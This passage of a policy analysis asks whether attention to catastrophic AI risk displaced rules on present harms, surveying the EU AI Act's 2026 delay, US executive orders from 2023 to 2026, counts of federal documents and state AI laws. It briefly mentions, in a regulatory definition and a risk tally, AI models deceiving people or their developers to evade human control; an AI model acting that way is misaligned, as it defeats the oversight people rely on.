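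Companies' choices about signing the Code give the critics a little support. The European Commission lists 21 companies that accepted all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophe, and declined the parts about copyright and openness. People who accuse the industry of deflecting attention would predict that choice, but xAI must still obey the law on both subjects. Meta signed nothing and, as Euronews (2025) reported, complained that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

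### The delay of 2026

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing and simplifying parts of the Act, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Accounts give different adoption dates because the regulation went through several stages. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in its title. It appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

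The amendment moved the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products it moved them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) emphasised. Combined with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the changes leave the law in this state:

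| Rules | Starting date | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Apply |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Apply, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of AI and labelling of deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Apply |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
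| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Do not apply yet |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Do not apply yet |

The delay shows again how little we can learn from counting articles. The amendment postponed nearly all of the 22 articles that define high-risk systems and set companies' obligations for them. The other 22, which cover matters such as testing bodies and certificates, already apply.

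The delay will affect some people for much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules don't cover a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The amendment clarifies that a company that has lawfully sold one unit may keep selling others of the same design. Under the old timetable, a hiring program first sold in October 2026 would have had to comply from the start. Now it may never have to, if its design stays the same. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

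Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 also have extra time to comply, until August 2027. This extension matters less than the equivalent rule for hiring software, because companies replace frontier models quickly, while an employer may keep the same hiring software for years.

The same amendment strengthened the law on other present harms. It bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to produce such material and others, including general image generators, that can easily produce it because their makers failed to install reasonable safeguards. The amendment also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their systems, but does not require them to check for bias.

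### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The amendment only partly fits the distraction argument. Rules on frontier models went ahead while rules on biased decisions were delayed, but rules on deepfakes and most of the bans and transparency duties also went ahead, and these all deal with present harms. The delayed rules were the ones that would have imposed detailed duties on the largest number of organisations.

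Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards, which were supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into measurable requirements for companies. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The reason is a serious one, because a company can hardly prove that it meets unfinished standards. It also explains much of the contrast with general-purpose models, whose providers had a finished Code to follow and a single enforcer in Brussels instead of separate authorities in 27 countries.

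Attention to frontier models probably had little to do with the missing standards. Separate standards bodies write them, national governments set up their own authorities, and neither group had put its work aside to study loss of control. But the European Union's amending regulation also cites late guidance and "common specifications", which the Commission can write itself when standards are missing. The Commission's experts took the Code of Practice from first draft to publication in under a year. If officials who would have written guidance on hiring and credit spent that year on the Code instead, work on catastrophe delayed protection against present harms. The AI Office's staff assignments for 2024 and 2025 would show whether this happened.

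Missing standards don't explain why the amendment weakened the duty to train staff in using AI, simplified paperwork for more companies, or moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to machinery's own safety law. Those changes fit the politics of competitiveness better. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points to the language of "simplification" and "burden reduction" that surrounded the amendment. Raposo thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, wanted lawmakers to go further, and says lawmakers mostly bought themselves time. Colorado also retreated from its law on high-risk AI, even though it wasn't waiting for European standards.

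Competitiveness also explains why the frontier rules survived. They affect only a handful of companies, most of them American, so keeping them cost European businesses little. Postponing the high-risk rules pleased thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. The frontier rules had also applied since August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed its changes, and most of the companies concerned had signed the Code.

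The 47 recitals explaining the amendment do not include danger from frontier models among the reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. Official explanations can leave out real motives, but lawmakers preoccupied with catastrophe would have had no obvious reason to hide it. Late standards and pressure to cut costs for business explain the delay well enough.

Crowding out is more likely in enforcement, which has now begun. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since August the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market, although it prefers to start with discussions. The amendment also made the office the sole supervisor of many everyday AI systems, including AI within very large online platforms and chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model.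 Staff who assess whether a new model could help make a pathogen now share a budget with staff who investigate whether a chatbot produces sexual images of real people. Lawmakers asked the Commission to give the office enough people for both jobs but set aside no money for them.

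## US executive orders and federal policy documents

Since 2023 American presidents have made most federal AI policy by executive order, a written instruction to government agencies that needs no vote in Congress and that the next president can cancel. An order in October 2023 introduced rules on frontier AI, bias and labour, and another cancelled them in January 2025. This doesn't fit the distraction argument, under which frontier rules should have grown while rules on bias and labour shrank. In 2026 the government brought back a weaker, voluntary form of frontier review but not the rules on biased decisions.

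### Biden's order of October 2023

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) two days before the Bletchley summit. The order fills 36 pages. The section on safety and security takes up about eight, as do the sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy combined.

The main frontier provision covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling cyberattacks, or deceiving people to evade human control. Companies developing them had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until officials set a better test, the duty applied to models trained with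 more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden also told agencies to develop screening for orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers could spot someone assembling a pathogen.

On present harms, Biden ordered, among other things:

- best practices for employers on job displacement and the monitoring of staff, and guidance that people whose work AI monitors must still get paid for all their hours;
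- guidance on discrimination in federal contractors' hiring software and in the screening of tenants;
- a report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing and police surveillance;
- a programme to track medical errors caused by AI, including those due to bias;
- a review of the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

Even the section on safety and security covered some present harms, such as AI-generated child abuse material and sexual images of real people.

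Biden's order gave about equal space to catastrophic risk and present harms, but its measures on catastrophic risk were more binding. It required frontier developers to report, whereas most of its work on present harms consisted of guidance and reports, and it only "encouraged" independent regulators to act on biased lending.

Some of that difference comes from the president's legal powers. To require reports from frontier AI developers, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Anti-discrimination law already covered employers and landlords, so guidance on how it applied to software could have real effects. A president can't command local police, so for them the criminal justice report would have been only advice. Biden did have direct control over the government's own use of AI, and he ordered stricter safeguards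 there for systems that affect people's rights, including checks for discrimination and a way to get a human to reconsider a decision.

The work on present harms went ahead. The housing department published its guidance on tenant screening in May 2024, and the Justice Department finished its report on criminal justice that December. The Commerce Department collected some reports from frontier developers, but the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024 never took effect. These departments employ different people, so frontier work may still have displaced work elsewhere. But if it had left the government unable to do other work, officials should have finished the frontier rule rather than the tenant guidance and the criminal justice report.

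### What fell in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, the revocation appears in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, the 59th item in a list of revocations. That single item revoked both the frontier AI rules and the civil rights rules.

Three days later Trump signed an order on AI itself. The order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done because of Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American AI "dominance". Trump also called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

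The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to revoke Biden's order, on the grounds that it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The complaint about innovation applied to the whole order, while the one about ideology applied mainly to the parts on equity and civil rights.

In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI. The new rules still require testing, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits, but they drop the separate duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

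An order of 23 April 2025 that was not mainly about AI may matter more to people whom software treats unfairly. Trump told agencies to stop relying, as far as possible, on disparate-impact liability, the legal rule that a practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group much more than others without good reason, even when nobody intended it. The rule is well suited to biased software because there is usually no intent for a court to examine when a hiring program rejects far more women than men. The order covered lending, housing and employment whether or not AI was involved, so worry about extinction from AI can't explain it.

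In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits agencies to buying language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". One of its examples was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024. The order addresses what the administration sees as a present harm, political slant in model output, but it doesn't help people who are denied loans by biased software.

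The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day. The website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* presents the plan as a way to win a race for "global dominance". The plan directed officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's standard guide to AI risk. But it also called for testing frontier models for national security risks and for a research hub on AI's effects on workers. Frontier risk thus remained part of stated federal policy after the revocation.

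In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws, which include laws on frontier models as well as on bias. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department later joined a suit against it by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Trump also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

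### The safety institute changes its name

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In March 2025 Wired reported that officials had rewritten the instructions for scientists who work with the institute, removing "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it wanted and adding a request to reduce "ideological bias". That June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

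The British government had excluded bias from its institute's work so that the institute could concentrate on the most serious risks. American officials removed the language of both camps at once, so it is hard to say that one displaced the other. The American centre kept testing models after it was renamed. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (Digital Policy Alert, *frontier AI national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). Companies may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

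### Frontier review returns in 2026

The change came after Anthropic previewed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The model can find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. By June the company said it had found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Trump planned to sign an order in response on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The original draft asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

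The text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), runs to less than three pages, and most of it is about defending computer systems. Its frontier provision revives only part of what Trump had revoked:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' part | They must report | They may take part |
| Which models | More than 10^26 training operations, until officials set another test | Strong cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark |
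| Dangers in the definition | Include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Who sets or applies the test | The commerce secretary | The director of the National Security Agency |

Trump also ruled out using the order to create mandatory licences for AI models. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order gives no specifics on safety testing and that the Commerce Department was already running a voluntary programme. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a larger change. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the order imposes almost nothing on developers but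 came from a president who had spent the previous year removing such rules.

The order addresses one present harm, hacking. It requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools against hackers, and prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. It does not address biased decisions, job loss or surveillance.

A Republican and a Democrat in Congress also put frontier models first. Their draft bill, dated the same day, is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), and it opens with a title on frontier AI governance.

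On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to settle how the review would work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not published the rules. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials test for anything besides hacking.

The autumn's alarm about extinction produced even less regulation. On 29 September, about three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump thus adopted as a brand a term that people who fear extinction have long used for the danger. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that technology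 companies signed a separate accord. JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Sorting the orders by the kind of risk they deal with involves some judgement, particularly for cyberattacks:

| Order | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Both or neither |
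|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Adds frontier reporting and DNA screening | Adds guidance on work, housing, credit and privacy, and safeguards on agencies' AI | Both: cyber defence |
| January 2025 (two orders) | Revoke the reporting duty | Revoke the basis for the guidance | |
| April 2025, on disparate impact | | Weakens action against unintended discrimination | |
| July 2025, on "woke AI" | | Restricts political slant in models that agencies buy | |
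| November 2025, on AI for science | | | Neither |
| December 2025 | Challenges state laws | Challenges state laws | |
| June 2026 | Adds voluntary review | | Both: cyber defence and prosecution of hackers |
| September 2026 | | | Neither: changes the official term |

### Why only one kind came back

Extinction warnings explain this record poorly. They were most influential in Washington in 2023, when Biden acted on both kinds of risk, and they can't explain why both kinds of rule were later removed. The frontier review of June 2026 came before the Hugging Face break-in of July and Coxon's resignation, so neither event could have caused it.

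Fear of cyberattacks fits the dates much better. Mythos Preview appeared in April, the testing agreements followed in May and the order in June. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, describes months of reported debate inside the administration, with national security officials who feared such models on one side. The order's definition of a covered model also concerns only hacking. An administration moved by the prospect of extinction would presumably have asked about loss of control or engineered pathogens too, as Biden had.

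The warnings may still have helped indirectly. The institute that now tests frontier models exists because of concern about AI catastrophe in 2023. Officials who had spent two years hearing about dangerous capabilities may also have understood the significance of Mythos faster.

None of this explains why rules on bias were not revived, but there is a strong partisan explanation. Trump attacked "engineered social agendas" in his first week, ordered agencies to move away from disparate-impact law in April 2025 and singled out Colorado's discrimination law in December, all before Mythos existed. Frontier review could have crowded out protection against biased software only if this administration would otherwise have offered some, and these actions suggest it would not have.

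Labour is a less clear case, since many Republican voters fear for their jobs too. The action plan's research hub and retraining proposals resemble the studies and training in Biden's order. Nothing seems to have replaced Biden's guidance on worker monitoring and pay. An administration that wants companies to adopt AI quickly has its own reasons not to restrict how they use it on their staff.

Other present harms did get federal attention in these years. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which passed with votes from both parties. It makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent and requires websites to remove them. Judging by that law and the exemption for child safety, federal policy addressed the present harms that Republicans were willing to act on. Sorting policy into present and catastrophic risks hides this, because deepfakes and biased lending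 are both present harms, yet federal attention to deepfakes grew while attention to biased lending shrank.

The record also bears on the reverse charge, that association with campaigns against bias harmed work on catastrophe. Biden's order combined reporting requirements for frontier models with provisions on equity and civil rights, and the platform that promised to revoke it criticized its ideology. A separate order on frontier models might have lasted longer. But the platform also criticized the order's effect on innovation, and in 2026 technology leaders objected to a voluntary review and got it shortened, even though the text did not mention equity.

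The critics' best remaining argument is that federal officials hear from some experts and not others. When officials discussed AI risk in August 2026, they met the companies that build frontier models and the company that sells them chips. The people who would have spoken about tenant screening under Biden's order had no equivalent meeting. Talk of catastrophe helped the companies keep their access to officials, but it did not cause the others' exclusion.

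### What 684 federal documents cover

Executive orders are a small part of federal policy, which also includes bills, laws, regulations and agency guidance. The broadest count of what these documents cover is the *MIT AI Governance Map*, which researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative produced with Georgetown's CSET. They used a language model to sort more than 1,000 AI policy documents, mostly American, by which of 24 risks each one covers.

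The model gives a document one of three scores for each risk:

1. The document does not mention the risk.
2. The document mentions it briefly, in no more than a few sentences, and describes no specific measures against it.
3. The document describes measures against it clearly and in detail, usually in at least a paragraph.

A document has to address the risk itself to score above 1. For example, a bill that sets up an advisory board doesn't count as covering failures of governance unless it discusses how such boards can fail.

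According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the most widely covered risks across the whole collection are attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The economic devaluation of human work, the centralisation of power and environmental harm are among the least covered, and the welfare of AI systems and the risks of many AI agents interacting are covered even less.

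Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, give exact figures for 684 federal documents with their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These are the counts most relevant to the distraction argument:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
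| Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
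| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Centralisation of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 |

Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or deceiving people, come up in 41% more documents than discrimination does. The gap nearly disappears when counting only documents that cover the topics in detail, with 40 for dangerous capabilities and 37 for discrimination. A few errors by the language model could reverse that order.

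The risk closest to the extinction scenario, an AI system pursuing its own goals against human wishes, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination. There are too few federal documents about machines taking over to explain why job quality and the environment are at the bottom of the list.

Critics who say present harms are neglected have a stronger case when it comes to work. Only seven of the 684 documents cover inequality and worse jobs in detail, although job loss is the harm that newspapers report most. Hung and colleagues suggest that such risks raise questions of fairness on which the many parties involved rarely agree. Security and privacy fit into categories that regulators already use. This difference would help explain the neglect even if talk of extinction played no part.

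Centralisation of power is a neglected risk that both camps have reason to worry about. Nearly a quarter of the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put it among their top three concerns, but only one federal document covers it in detail.

The study's figures on weapons are ambiguous because its appendix swaps the descriptions of two labels, one covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm and the other covering fraud and scams. One of these risks appears in 160 documents and the other in 112, but it isn't clear which is which.

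### How far to trust the count

The language model's mistakes tend to overstate how many risks a document covers. The MIT researchers found that it often marks a document as covering a risk merely because the document uses governance vocabulary. On an older dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, they warned against relying on the high rank of "governance failure" because the model had badly misapplied the term. They are still validating the method. Their pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

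The collection also includes proposals, many of which never become law. It gives every document the same weight, so Biden's 36-page order counts as much as a section of a flood-monitoring bill that mentions machine learning as a research topic. Counting these documents shows what officials and legislators write about, but it is weak evidence of whom the rules protect.

The collection also mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, which affects the count for present harms in particular. Employers who use biased hiring software, for example, can break decades-old civil rights laws that the count doesn't include. No equivalent laws of that age cover models that deceive their developers. Legislators who care equally about present harms and dangerous capabilities might therefore write more new documents about dangerous capabilities, because older law covers less of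 that subject. Existing banking rules may also explain why finance appears in fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad type of risk, even though experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks.

Finally, the count combines six years, so it can't show a rise or a fall. Because the documents in the collection are dated, researchers could compare the number that cover discrimination in detail before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, separately for each party and for bills and enacted laws. It would support the distraction argument if the number fell among legislators who had taken up frontier risk but not among their colleagues.

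The researchers could also count the documents that mention both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. If the two were unrelated, about 16 of the 684 documents would mention both (87 × 123 ÷ 684). A much higher count would suggest that people who write about one tend to write about the other, and a much lower count would suggest that they choose between them. The researchers would have to account for document length, because a long document such as Biden's order is more likely to mention both subjects even if they are unrelated.

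## US state bills and laws

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress has, and they keep public records of bills, hearings and votes. Those records are a good place to check whether bills on frontier AI displace rules on present harms.

### What legislators proposed in 2025

Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, sorted 210 bills from 42 states by subject. They work for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, and chose bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI. These are the categories that matter most for the distraction argument:

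| Category | Share in the chart | Approximate number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions and other high-risk AI | 11.7% | 28 |
| Generative AI, mostly labelling of content | 10.9% | 26 |
| Employment | 9.6% | 23 |
| Health | 8.8% | 21 |
| "AI safety" | 5.4% | 13 |
| Chatbots | 3.8% | 9 |
| Frontier or foundation models | 2.9% | 7 |

The last column is reconstructed from the chart's percentages. The smallest category is 0.4% of the total, but one bill out of 210 would be 0.5%, so the total must be larger than 210. A total of 239 fits every percentage. Some bills probably got more than one label, as the California and New York frontier bills did in Gluck and colleagues' supplement to the study. The difference is small, since seven bills would be 3.3% of 210 instead of 2.9% of 239.

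The "AI safety" category covers bills that require safety testing, published safety protocols or whistleblower protection, whether or not the harm is catastrophic. Even if all 13 AI safety labels concerned catastrophic risk, and none belonged to a bill that already had a frontier label, the two categories would make up only 20 labels, or 8%, compared with 72, or 30%, for automated decisions, employment and health.

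The study also leaves out many bills on present harms, because Gluck and colleagues excluded changes to criminal law and bills on elections and housing. Deepfake bills often change criminal law or deal with elections. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted more broadly and found 1,208 AI bills in 2025, up from 634 the year before. Seven frontier bills would be about 0.6% of that total. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, found that the five most common themes were government use of AI, consumer protection, labelling, child safety, and biometrics and deepfakes. The number of bills nearly doubled in a year, so a handful of frontier bills can't have kept legislators from writing many others.

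### What became law in 2025

MultiState also sorted the 144 AI laws that states enacted that year. Sixty-seven were about deepfakes, 28 put specific duties on private developers or users of AI, 22 dealt only with government use, and 27 imposed no duties. Only two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were about the safety of frontier models.

There were few frontier bills, but an unusually large share became law, about two in seven, compared with none of the employment bills in the study by Gluck and colleagues. Their count of 20 enacted bills obscures this difference because it includes nine that were still awaiting a governor's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom of California later vetoed at least three of those nine, including the only employment bill. A critic could fairly say that frontier bills did best at the stage that matters, enactment. But with only two successes, the rate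 means little without knowing why each bill passed or failed.

### The 2026 sessions

Legislators introduced even more bills in 2026, and chatbots became the most common subject. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup lobbying group Engine, reports more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. The widely quoted count of 109 AI laws by July comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Brennen directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counted separately from MultiState and found 159 AI laws in 2025.

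| | Count for 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | More than 1,500 |
| AI laws enacted by 1 July | 109, in 29 states |
| Chatbot bills | About 100 |
| Chatbot laws enacted by 1 July | 14 |
| Frontier bills | At least 9, in 6 states |
| New state laws with a full set of frontier duties | 1, in Illinois |

The figure for frontier bills is a minimum. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) named eight early in the year, in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and the Illinois bill that eventually passed makes nine. Four of the eight also included duties to protect children, such as publishing a child safety plan. Their sponsors evidently saw no need to choose between frontier AI and child safety, although none of the four seems to have become law.

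By the same date in 2025, states had enacted 121 AI laws, and 39 states had passed at least one. Fewer states acted in 2026, which Brennen thinks may be due to pressure from Washington after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The order exempted child safety and data centres, and states then legislated heavily on both. Brennen also describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

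A count of enacted laws can seem to show that concern about AI catastrophe is displacing attention to present harms if it is taken before some legislatures finish their work. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows selected bills in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. On 3 August, every enacted law on its list concerned AI developers, and its sections for employment, health care and consumer protection had none. Two months later, California, whose legislature finishes later than most, had new laws on firing, workplace surveillance and clinical decisions.

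### What the frontier laws require

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to undergo outside audits and to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then asked a group of experts to recommend workable rules. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with SB 53, which dropped both requirements.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's order. Developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty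 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, that maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine such a company 3%.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law almost exactly, which they did in 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which imposes similar duties and adds yearly outside audits from 2028. OpenAI had opposed earlier frontier bills but endorsed SB 315. According to Engine, OpenAI described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

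### What the laws on present harms require

Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious American law against algorithmic discrimination. It would have required the makers and users of AI systems that shape decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care against discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess the effects of their systems. Legislators postponed it in 2025, xAI sued with the Justice Department's support, and a court paused enforcement before the law took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which replaced it with notice and disclosure requirements that start in January 2027.

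The 2024 law would have required employers to look for bias in their hiring software. Under the new law, an applicant turned down by a biased program should at least learn that software played a part, but has to do much more to find out whether it was fair.

States were far more willing to regulate chatbots. By September 2026, twelve had laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Most require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, to protect children, and to respond when someone mentions suicide. California went further that month with SB 1119, which requires risk assessments and independent child safety audits. Laws on AI in health insurance are narrower still. Colorado's, for example, bars insurers from denying coverage solely because of AI-generated data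 about groups and requires a qualified person to make the final decision on any denial that AI recommends.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nearly the same as California's, after amendment | Signed December 2025 |
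| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Enacted 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Makers and users of AI in important decisions | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk management, impact assessments | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 189 | Makers and users of AI in important decisions | Notice and disclosure | Starts January 2027 |
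| Companion chatbot laws in 12 states | Chatbot operators | Disclosure, protection of children, response to suicidal users | Three in effect by September 2026, nine due in 2027 |
| Colorado HB 1139 | Health insurers | Human decision on denials that AI recommends | Enacted 2026 |
| California AB 621 | Companies that provide services to deepfake pornography sites | Stop supporting such a site after receiving notice | Enacted |

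Laws on both kinds of risk weakened in similar ways. California dropped audit and shutdown requirements for frontier models, and Colorado dropped requirements for reasonable care and impact assessments in automated decisions. Both states kept mostly disclosure requirements. If frontier rules had advanced at the expense of discrimination rules, they should have become stronger as the discrimination rules weakened. Illinois' audits fit that pattern, but California ordered audits of children's chatbots in the same year.

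The order of events also fits poorly with the distraction argument. Virginia's governor vetoed a discrimination bill in 2025, and Colorado postponed its discrimination law that summer, before any state had enacted a frontier law. Neither state has enacted a frontier law since. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups fought the broad frameworks, warning that they would stifle innovation. That opposition would explain the veto and the postponement even if frontier bills had no effect.

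### California signs one bill and vetoes another

The critics' best example should be California in 2025, where a bill on frontier AI became law and a bill on automated management did not. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. It would also have required employers to tell workers about such software and give them access to the data behind a decision.

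| | SB 53, on frontier models | SB 7, on automated management |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | California Federation of Labor Unions |
| Other support | Anthropic, the Service Employees International Union, civil society and AI safety groups | Worker advocates |
| Opposition | Business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce | The Chamber of Commerce |
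| Who would have to comply | A few large developers, for most duties | All employers |
| Assembly vote, September 2025 | 45 to 7 | 45 to 17 |
| Governor's decision | Signed 29 September | Vetoed 13 October |

Supporters of SB 7 argued that nobody was held accountable for mistakes made by software that manages workers. McNerney said more than 550 such products were on the market and that some had led to people being fired by mistake, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). In *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill's burden on "employers of every size" and put the possible cost above $1 billion. That estimate came from an opponent of the bill, but the bill would certainly have affected many businesses. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, noted that the bill made no exception for small firms or nonprofits.

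Newsom said he shared the concern about AI at work but found the bill's restrictions "overly broad". Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he also thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would partly cover the subject. His veto letter criticised "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that use even routine digital tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. None of these reasons depends on SB 53, Wiener's frontier AI bill.

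SB 53 also took very little of the legislature's time in the final week. On 11 September, the day the Assembly passed SB 7, its privacy committee held an extra hearing on SB 53 because of the late amendments. The chair allowed two witnesses on each side two minutes each, or eight minutes of main testimony in total, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

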